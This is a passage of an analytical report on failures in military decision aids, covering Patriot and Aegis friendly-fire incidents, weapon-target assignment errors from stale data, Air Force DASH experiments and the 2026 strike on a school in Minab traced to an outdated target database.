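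The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot's death brought the number of aircrew killed to three. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board says that batteries mistook one of the two aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 was the one mistaken for a ballistic missile. The board warns that there is often too little data to establish exact causes, and its summary doesn't explain how the software or the crew misidentified the F/A-18. The evidence that the classification rule was at fault is therefore much stronger for the Tornado.

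In the third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot believed the Patriot battery was an enemy missile system and bombed a radar in response, but nobody died.

### One minute, and training to trust the system

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and taught them about generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or how to recognise false alarms. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the aircraft's first classification and its destruction.

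The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and accepts that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, because people could not keep up. The design was poorly suited to Iraq, where the batteries faced a handful of missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights. The term "automation bias" usually describes an operator's lapse, but these crews relied on the software as the Army had taught them to.

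The crew also had little to check it against. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the force. It reported that Patriot, the airborne warning aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share and match their tracks, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

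The British board listed eight contributory factors, of which only one was a rule in Patriot's software.

| Contributory factor | What went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | A descending jet fitted the description of a missile | Software rule |
| Rules of engagement | They allowed the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft with the wrong label | Orders |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Training |
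| Autonomous operation | The crew lacked the wider air picture | Equipment and deployment |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes | Procedure |
| Tornado's IFF | It failed without the aircrew knowing | Equipment |
| Routing and airspace control | Planners did not allow for the Patriot batteries' positions | Planning |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | Orders |

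The board did not rank these factors, and Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. If the classification criteria had been tight enough, the missile symbol would not have appeared and the crew would not have had to decide whether to fire in self-defence. A working IFF would have had the same effect. The broad classification rule was therefore necessary for the accident but could not have caused it alone.

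The proposed fixes were just as varied. British recommendations included checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. The Defense Science Board wanted a fix for Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more oversight and control by Patriot operators. More control without more information would have been of limited use to the crew in Kuwait, who had one minute and the same incomplete picture as the software, and so had few grounds for overruling it.

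### USS Gettysburg, 2024: faulty systems and a decision to fire

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg carries Aegis and was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's strike group, at which Houthi forces in Yemen had fired missiles and drones that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation, reports that those aboard had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The first jet's two crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

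U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes of the incident: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (colleagues willing to challenge a mistake), and a lack of cohesion across the group. It mentions no technical faults, but the investigation itself, as TWZ and Air Force Times quote it, describes many.

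Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and tracks, had deteriorated over the preceding weeks and had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship's IFF failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old returns and sometimes not matching its replies to tracks from the network that combines different units' radar data. Because a helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

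The people on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both it and Link 16 were working. This made the missing replies much more misleading than if the crew had known of the fault, because a sailor who believes the equipment works will read silence as a sign of an enemy. Air Force Times reports that the jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Neither account says whether the software or a sailor changed "unknown" to "cruise missile", so they do not establish that a classification rule was at fault.

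The investigation is much clearer about the decision to fire. Task & Purpose quotes its finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Investigators judged the decision wrong given all the information available to the captain, but accepted that earlier events, some outside his control, had limited his options. He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense, investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025.

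Some of that loss of awareness had built up over weeks. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and the air wing's defence briefing did not reach every unit. The Houthis then responded faster than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors.

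Current information about friendly aircraft would have helped the two jets a great deal, though newer intelligence about Houthi missiles would not have. At Dhahran, by contrast, better inputs would still have gone into a bad calculation. The Gettysburg's problem also differed from a stale database entry, because the network and the IFF system already covered the aircraft but their identities were not reaching the display reliably. Investigators concluded that the captain should not have fired even on the information he had, so the missing data does not fully explain the decision.

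Software did contribute to the IFF trouble. A Navy official told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The officials described the IFF problem as a fault in how systems exchanged identification data, unlike Patriot's fault, which was its broad definition of a missile. The public evidence does not rule out a classification error as well, because the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the question of whether the crew, the software or both failed to recognise an aircraft's IFF in a later incident.

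On the carrier, the strike group's military lawyer was the first to notice that something was seriously wrong, after seeing friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

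## Assigning weapons to threats: when the rule or its numbers are wrong

The crews in Kuwait and the Red Sea mistook aircraft for missiles and fired at them. An aid can also fail when every label on the screen is right, by assigning the wrong interceptors to the threats, or too few. Cruz and colleagues rated poor assignments a high risk in their airfield scenario, where two aids disagreed, but did not explain what would cause them. The fault can lie in the numbers the aid uses or in the rule it applies to them.

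### The expected loss of a plan

Weapon-target assignment usually starts from a formula for the average damage that will get past the defence under a given plan:

Expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × ∏ⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The threats are numbered by i and the weapons by j. Vᵢ is the value of threat i, meaning the damage it will do if it gets through, in whatever units the staff have chosen. The kill probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon j destroys threat i, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that it fails. ∏ multiplies the failure chances of all the weapons assigned to a threat, which gives the chance that the threat survives. If no weapon is assigned to a threat, the product is 1 and the threat's full value counts as lost. Σ adds up the results for all the threats. The software looks for the plan with the smallest total, and each weapon can go to only one threat.

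A computer can check every plan when there are only a handful of weapons. But if each of 20 different interceptors can go to any of 20 threats, there are 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about three billion years. Good algorithms can skip most of the plans, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, so an aid that must answer in seconds often has to settle for an approximate solution.

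A common approximation, the greedy method, repeatedly picks the single pairing that cuts the expected loss most and never revises it. Suppose threats A and B each have a value of 10. Interceptor X has a kill probability of 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B, while interceptor Y has 0.8 against A and 0.1 against B. The greedy method assigns X to A, because that pairing saves the most, which leaves Y for B. The expected loss is 1 + 9 = 10. Swapping the two interceptors would cut it to 2 + 2 = 4. All the inputs are correct, so the extra loss of 6 comes entirely from the method.

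### An upgraded threat and an old kill probability

Now suppose three identical interceptors face threat A, with a value of 10, and threat B, with a value of 6. The file gives each interceptor a kill probability of 0.95 against A and 0.7 against B. The greedy method always finds the best plan when the interceptors are identical, so the search causes no error here. But the file predates an enemy upgrade to A, and the true kill probability against A is now 0.5.

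| Interceptors on A | Interceptors on B | Expected loss according to the file | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 4.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 5.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 10.16 |

The aid recommends one interceptor on A and two on B. Using the file's numbers, the expected loss under that plan is 10 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.3² = 1.04. Using the true numbers, it is 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3² = 5.54, while assigning two to A and one to B would reduce it to 4.30.

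The wrong plan therefore raises the loss by 1.24, from 4.30 to 5.54. The forecast understates the true loss by much more, 4.50. Most of that gap, 3.26, would remain even under the best plan, because A has become harder to stop. But the commander doesn't know that it has. A fourth interceptor would reduce the loss by 2.5 against the upgraded threat, but by less than 0.5 according to the file, so there seems little point in asking for one.

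A stale figure can make an aid underestimate losses even when its recommended plan is still the best one. If the upgrade had cut the kill probability only to 0.9, one on A and two on B would still be the best plan, but the expected loss would be 1.54 instead of the forecast 1.04. The best plan changes only when the true figure falls below about 0.85. An engineer who checks only whether new data changes the aid's recommendations could therefore miss a serious error in its forecasts.

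The crew could notice fairly quickly from its own results that the figure is stale. Two interceptors fired at A would both miss only once in 400 attempts if the file were right, but once in four at the true figure. However, someone has to record the misses and compare them with the file, and a launcher fault or a bad track could also have caused the misses.

Looking between shots also helps, though a fast missile may leave no time for a second shot. Suppose the battery fires one interceptor at each threat and holds the third until it can see what has survived. It then fires at A if A is still there, and otherwise at B. The old figure and the true one lead to the same orders, and the true expected loss is 3.67, lower than for any plan that commits all three interceptors at once. In the assess stage of the kill chain, the battery observes something it would otherwise have had to estimate from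 the file.

### A correct figure in a formula that no longer fits

Updating the file fixes the problem only if the formula still describes the fight. The formula multiplies the interceptors' chances of failure, which is valid only if they fail independently, as they might if each miss came from a random fault in that one missile.

Suppose instead that the upgrade to A is a jammer, with a 50% chance of defeating every interceptor of this type and a 50% chance of defeating none. The kill probability for a single shot is still 0.5, but a second interceptor adds nothing, because it meets the same jammer. Assigning two interceptors to A and one to B would now lose 5 + 1.8 = 6.80, while the original plan, based on the stale figure, would lose 5.54. Correcting the kill probability without changing the formula would therefore make the recommendation worse.

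Real failures probably lie between fully independent and fully shared. Testers can establish the average of 0.5 from single shots, but however many they fire, they can't learn how often two interceptors fail together. Measuring that requires firing pairs at the same threat, which costs more.

### A ship's laser and the closest drone

Some aids follow a simple rule about what to shoot first instead of optimising. *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms* (Edwards, 2021) compared two such rules in the laser simulations that Johnson reports. A swarm in this wargame could contain five kinds of drone. Scouts and fighters could not damage the ship. One kind of bomber did 1 unit of damage per hit, a suicide drone did 5, and a third kind launched a missile that could sink the ship with one hit.

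By default, the ship in the game shot at the closest drone, whatever its type. Edwards added a rule under which the ship ignored scouts and fighters and shot only at drones that could hurt it. A random number generator chose each swarm's composition and the ship's rule. The ship survived 66% of 161 runs under the closest-first rule and 89% of 112 runs under Edwards's rule.

The rules were assigned at random, so harder swarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The samples are small, but if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 14 to 33 percentage points. Edwards did not simulate mistakes in identifying drones, so the closest-first rule did worse with sound data, and the fix is to change the rule.

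The default rule probably did badly because the armed drones were the slowest. Scouts flew at 120 metres per second, fighters at 100 and all three armed types at 80. If they set off together from 5 kilometres away, a scout would reach the ship while the armed drones were still almost 1.7 kilometres out. The harmless drones would therefore tend to be closest, and the laser would spend its time on them first.

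The better rule gives scouts and fighters a value of zero in the assignment formula. That is right if the only aim is to keep this ship afloat in this battle. But a scout left alone can keep reporting the ship's position, and Edwards acknowledges that another friendly unit would have to deal with the drones the ship ignores. He would prefer the ship to shoot at everything whenever it could survive doing so. Johnson, who supervised the thesis, lists a model optimised for the wrong cost function among the root causes of failure in military aids. Defining a "win" as the ship's survival alone could become an example if a navy built that definition into an aid for a whole fleet. Other rules are also possible. Taylor (2021), in a companion thesis, proposes five strategies for a shipboard laser facing drone swarms.

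### Predicting which battles the ship would win

Edwards wanted an aid that could predict for the crew whether the ship would survive if it shot at everything. He trained three kinds of classifier on the 273 runs, using the numbers and types of drones and the ship's rule to predict a win or a loss. A classification tree applies a series of tests, such as whether there are more than a certain number of bombers. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, and logistic regression gives each factor a weight and adds them up. Edwards then tested all three on 69 new runs.

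| Classifier | Correct, closest first (35 runs) | Correct, dangerous only (34 runs) | Correct overall | Losses predicted as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | 27 | 33 | 60 (87%) | 1 |
| Random forest | 29 | 32 | 61 (88%) | 3 |
| Logistic regression | 30 | 27 | 57 (83%) | 5 |

These results are respectable, given that the ship won 75% of the training runs and always predicting a win would have been right about that often on similar swarms. But with only 69 test runs, the tree's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 93%, and there are too few runs to show whether the tree or the random forest is more accurate. Edwards preferred the tree partly because it made the fewest dangerous errors, in which the crew expects to win but loses the ship.

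He then retrained the tree with the new runs included and tested it on 69 more. It was again right in 60, but the dangerous errors rose from one to eight. Edwards found that some of the new swarms used tactics missing from the training data. In one, fighters screened the suicide drones long enough for them to reach the ship. In another, 23 missile-launching drones attacked behind a large number of fighters while the ship was shooting at the closest drone. Without a screen, it had taken 29 missile-launching drones to sink the ship, and the tree had learned from such unscreened attacks that the ship could easily defeat 23.

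Edwards reports that the tree was 96% accurate after a further round of training on 420 runs. The test also used 420 runs, apparently the same ones, so the figure partly measures how well the tree fits battles it was trained on. The 87% accuracy on new runs better indicates how the tree would do in the next battle, but only if the enemy's tactics resemble those in the data. Edwards measured how often the tree predicted the result correctly, but not how many ships its advice would have saved.

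The Navy has had some success testing a laser decision aid with users. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes an experiment in which sailors used a simulated aid for firing a high-energy laser. The developers measured the time to complete the kill chain, the share of targets neutralised, and the sailors' workload and trust. They concluded that sailors and software performed better together than separately.

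### DASH: Air Force crews and software on the same problems

The US Air Force has since compared assignment and planning software with working crews in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Most of the published figures come from the Air Force's press office or from officers involved in the programme.

The first experiment took place in April 2025. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no increase in mistakes. It also quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the programme, as saying the machines' errors were "on par with human error" after about a week of coding.

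DASH 2, that summer, was about weapon-target assignment itself. The task, "match effectors", was to find the best available weapon system for an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand, then had two weeks to build tools to help them. The final comparison set crews working alone against crews with the software. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force press release, gives these initial results:

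- The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, and 30 times as many options as crews working alone.
- Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.
- Its accuracy was on par with human performance.
- In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, sounded more cautious a few days later. He told reporters that the software had generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense reports that he described the errors as subtle and blamed them partly on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every factor and check. He expected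 that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

Claude's account is consistent with the press release, because crews also make unworkable plans, and software can match their accuracy while getting many plans wrong. Neither account gives the crews' error rate for DASH 2, so "on par" could mean both did well or both did badly.

His figures give a 400-fold difference in the rate of producing plans, but they leave out the time spent checking them. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each machine-made plan, and the human staff's plans need no further check. Ten plans then take a little over ten minutes, and the advantage shrinks from 400-fold to about fivefold. That is still a large gain, but it depends on the officer spotting the errors, and a subtle error may take longer than a minute to find. The most productive tools generate 300 solutions to each problem,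 and at one minute per solution an officer would need five hours to read them all for a single problem.

### An infrared weapon under cloud

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes an example of a plan that would not work. Claude described software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. The kill probability in the assignment formula would be correct for a clear day but much too high for a cloudy one.

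Whether the rule or the data was at fault depends on what the tool received. Developers need to change the rule if the tool received a weather report and didn't use it, but a better rule would not have helped if nobody supplied the weather. Claude said the algorithm was missing the right factors. But Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could never fully include weather during the 2025 series, and that staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The tools may therefore never have had the information they needed.

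A single algorithm change would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. If that figure is right, one fault in the method accounted for at least two-thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations, and fixing it would have taken little work. Supplying missing weather data, by contrast, would require a new feed and somebody to keep it current.

### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

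The most favourable result came from DASH 3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel. Participants had to do more than match weapons to targets. They produced whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and evaluators considered 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and they judged 97% of the best tool's options viable and valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme by then, said his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output, which language models sometimes produce).

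On these figures, the best tool had an error rate of 3%, compared with 52% for the people. A commander who refused to use the tool because it sometimes made mistakes would have been relying on people who made far more. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Ohlund explained the gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified approximations instead of the networks and performance data they knew. The 48% was therefore measured on unfamiliar problems, and the crews might do much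 better on their usual ones.

The 97% is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published scores for the others. Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance favours the software somewhat. That tool's developers had also converted the briefing material, including spreadsheets, into a form their software could use. This preparation was legitimate, but a real headquarters could do it only for material that arrives before the fight.

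That briefing, about 20 pages long, went to both people and software. It included the kill probabilities for the assignment formula, which are the chances that particular missiles and jammers would defeat particular targets. People forgot or misremembered the figures under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Perfect recall helps when the figures are right, but if one were stale, like the 0.95 for the upgraded threat, the software would apply it every time, and evaluators who worked from the same briefing could mark the resulting plan as valid. Neither published account of DASH 3 explains how the evaluators judged validity or mentions a test with outdated figures. DASH 3 also did not fully test the cloud problem, because people still entered weather data by hand.

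Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan, and the programme has since begun to join steps together. In May 2026 it ran a larger experiment called MASH. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* that tools from different companies identified possible targets, matched capabilities to them and generated courses of action. Another DASH followed in July, with tools for recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

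Small error rates add up when tools are used in sequence. If three tools are each right 97% of the time and err independently, all three will be right in about 91% of cases. At 90% each, the figure falls to 73%. A later tool might catch an earlier one's mistake, or might build a sound plan around the wrong target. Ohlund gave DefenseScoop no error rate for MASH, but said that early data showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" and that the analysis was still going on.

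## The school at Minab: a strike based on an outdated target record

Five months after DASH 3, US forces planned real strikes quickly, using some records that were years out of date. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base. Planners draw strike targets from the main US target database, the authoritative record of sites and their military function. It still listed the school's site as an IRGC facility.

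The US military opened a formal investigation in March but has not published the results. Most of the public detail comes from Bloomberg, whose longest account ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials who took part in the inquiry told Bloomberg that many small failures led to the strike, not one catastrophic decision. They cited gaps in the information about the site, a compressed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI.

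### Counts of the dead

*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the Minab school strike the deadliest reported of the war, but reported death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175 people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12.

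Bloomberg's first report on the inquiry, which the Los Angeles Times ran in June as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), put the death toll at nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg's September investigation put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put it at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 teachers, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

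Livingstone's report gives 168 as the total, while the Iranian count gives 168 as the number of children alone, so someone may have confused the two. Bloomberg and O'Connor give similar figures for the number of children, at 120 to 123.

### A site that changed and an entry that did not

Most of the dates come from satellite images. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarising a CNN report, describes images from 2013, 2016 and 2025. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, describes the changes visible by 2017 and 2018.

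| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The base and the school's site form one compound | IRGC facility |
| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance divide the school from the base | No change |
| 2017 | The dividing walls and entrances are complete | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | No change |
| 2019 | The changes are still visible | An analyst notes them in a tool with no link to the target database |
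| After 2019 | The school remains open | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the database |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard | Still an IRGC facility |

The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian summary of Bloomberg's findings. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

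NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Those two details are hard to reconcile, because a picture taken seven years before the strike would date from early 2019, when the dividing walls had stood for about two years. Either the picture was older than that, or it showed the changes and nobody recognised them. CNN's sources said the intelligence on the neighbouring IRGC site was more than ten years old, which would fit a picture of the undivided compound. A newer picture would have helped if the old one predated the walls, but not if the old one showed the changes and the reviewers missed them.

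An analyst noticed that the Minab entry was stale, but it stayed wrong for almost seven more years. The analyst recorded the problem in a digital intelligence tool, and nobody copied the remarks to the database that planners used. An analyst who has entered a remark in an official system has some reason to think the job is done, so the missing link between the two systems was at least partly at fault.

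Other links were missing too. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The target database, MIDB (the Modernized Integrated Database), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS (the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System), but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO, the congressional watchdog that investigated the Dhahran attack, criticised long-standing deficiencies. In the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson addressed neither directly and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

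The United States had made a similar mistake in May 1999, when an American bomber hit China's embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate their intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and that none of the databases used to check targets held the embassy's correct location.

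### What Maven did with the entry

According to New York Times reporting relayed by Gizmodo, the DIA labelled the school as a target and passed that information to US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region. Officers at Centcom then used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates, according to Futurism, which cites the same newspaper. The coordinates seem to have been accurate, since the missiles hit the site on the list, but the description of what stood there was wrong.

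Planners put the site into the Maven Smart System along with many others. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. Google withdrew after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing the work, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!. The current system combines more than 150 data inputs. In Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, describes three of its jobs in the campaign:

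- It merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield.
- It identified the friendly unit in the best position to strike a given target.
- It generated courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

Albergotti adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude had a much larger role and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts don't establish which component, if any, proposed the school as a target. NDTV reports only that Maven's recommended targets for the first day eventually included the site.

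Maven could have recommended the site even if its software worked correctly. Officials told Bloomberg that sites linked to the IRGC's naval forces were high on the target list because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. A sound ranking method would therefore put a site filed as an IRGC naval facility near the top. Correcting the entry, rather than rewriting the method, would have removed the school from the list. The site already had a label, so the mistake need not have come from Maven's image detectors, which Air Force Times reports are about 60% accurate.

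### Reviewers who worked from the same label

People reviewed the target after Maven had processed it. The New Indian Express lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders, and reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If each of the five reviewers independently missed one wrong label in five, all five would miss only about one in 3,000. But if they all take the label from the same file without looking for outside evidence, they will tend to miss the same errors. A lawyer, for example, can correctly conclude that an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target without learning that the building is a school.

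At least four checks could have brought in other evidence. One is target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, which US targeting doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

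Staff could also have compared old and new pictures. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have been a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen an anomaly, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare satellite images. But a reviewer with only an old picture has little reason to suspect a change and ask for the comparison.

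No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten to one. One person could not have examined 1,000 targets in a few days. A specialist review wasn't mandatory, and the officials said only that it could have reduced the risk.

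The targeting software had built-in alerts that, according to CNN's sources, warned when intelligence had gone years without an update and needed rechecking. Mail.ru's summary of the CNN report places the alerts in MIDB and MARS, so some part of MARS was apparently already in use. A senior officer had to approve any site with such an alert before it could be added to the target list, but commanders disregarded the alerts to save time.

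In the days before the war, analysts were updating thousands of entries, starting with mobile targets and those that most threatened US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. This order made sense because a mobile launcher can move within hours, so its entry goes out of date fastest, and an overlooked launcher could kill Americans. But the analysts had not reached every fixed site when the bombing began. A building's entry can look more reliable than it is, because its coordinates stay correct for decades even though its use may change.

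### How many old entries are wrong

A simple model can show how errors accumulate in a file, although an entry's age doesn't show whether that entry is wrong. The model assumes that 1% of the sites change use each year regardless of their history, that none change back, and that nobody updates the file. The chance that an entry is still correct after t years is e^(−0.01t), so the share of wrong entries is 1 − e^(−0.01t). After seven years, that share is 1 − e^(−0.07), or 6.8%.

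| Age of the entries | Share wrong | Wrong entries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 10 |
| 7 years | 6.8% | 68 |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 95 |
| 20 years | 18.1% | 181 |

The 1% is an assumption, not an estimate for Iran, and not all of the first day's targets had seven-year-old entries. Most changes of use would also be much less dangerous than the one at Minab. A strike on a closed barracks or an empty warehouse would waste a missile but might kill nobody.

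The model also helps explain why officers might set aside an alert based on age alone. If every entry is seven years old, every entry triggers the alert, and about 14 are correct for each one that is wrong. An officer who checked a few and found them all correct could easily conclude that the alerts were a formality. That doesn't justify ignoring them, because 68 wrong entries in 1,000 would be far too many to accept for air strikes. But an alert is more useful when it comes with specific evidence, such as a new wall or a school's name on a public map.

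Officers could also have postponed strikes on the fixed sites they had not checked, since the buildings would still be there a week later. The delay would have reduced the surprise that planners wanted. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's general counsel's office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding quickly to an attack, especially when a country chooses when to start the fighting.

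### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor puts the total after one month at 13,000. Officials told Bloomberg that work that once took hours took minutes with Maven, which helps explain how staff could prepare so many strikes so quickly.

If the share of strikes that are mistakes stays the same, striking 20 times as many targets per day produces 20 times as many mistakes. If one in ten of the 68 wrong entries per 1,000 is for a site that has become civilian, there are 6.8 such sites per 1,000 entries. If human review catches 90% of these, forces would hit 0.68 civilian sites by mistake for every 1,000 targets.

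| Targets struck per day | Expected mistaken strikes on civilian sites | Average interval between them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.034 a day | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 0.68 a day | 1.5 days |

The software and the staff are as accurate in the second row as in the first. If haste also reduced the share of errors that reviewers catch from 90% to 70%, the number of mistakes at 1,000 targets a day would triple to about two.

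A slower campaign gives people time to learn from the first mistake, though speed alone would not change the number of mistakes if the military eventually struck the same 1,000 targets with the same care. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. At 50 targets a day, planners would still have had about 950 left and could have paused to look for other fixed sites with old entries. At 1,000 a day, few would have remained by the next morning.

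Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, makes a similar point in O'Connor's article. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and he says AI that only copies existing military tasks can produce such errors faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

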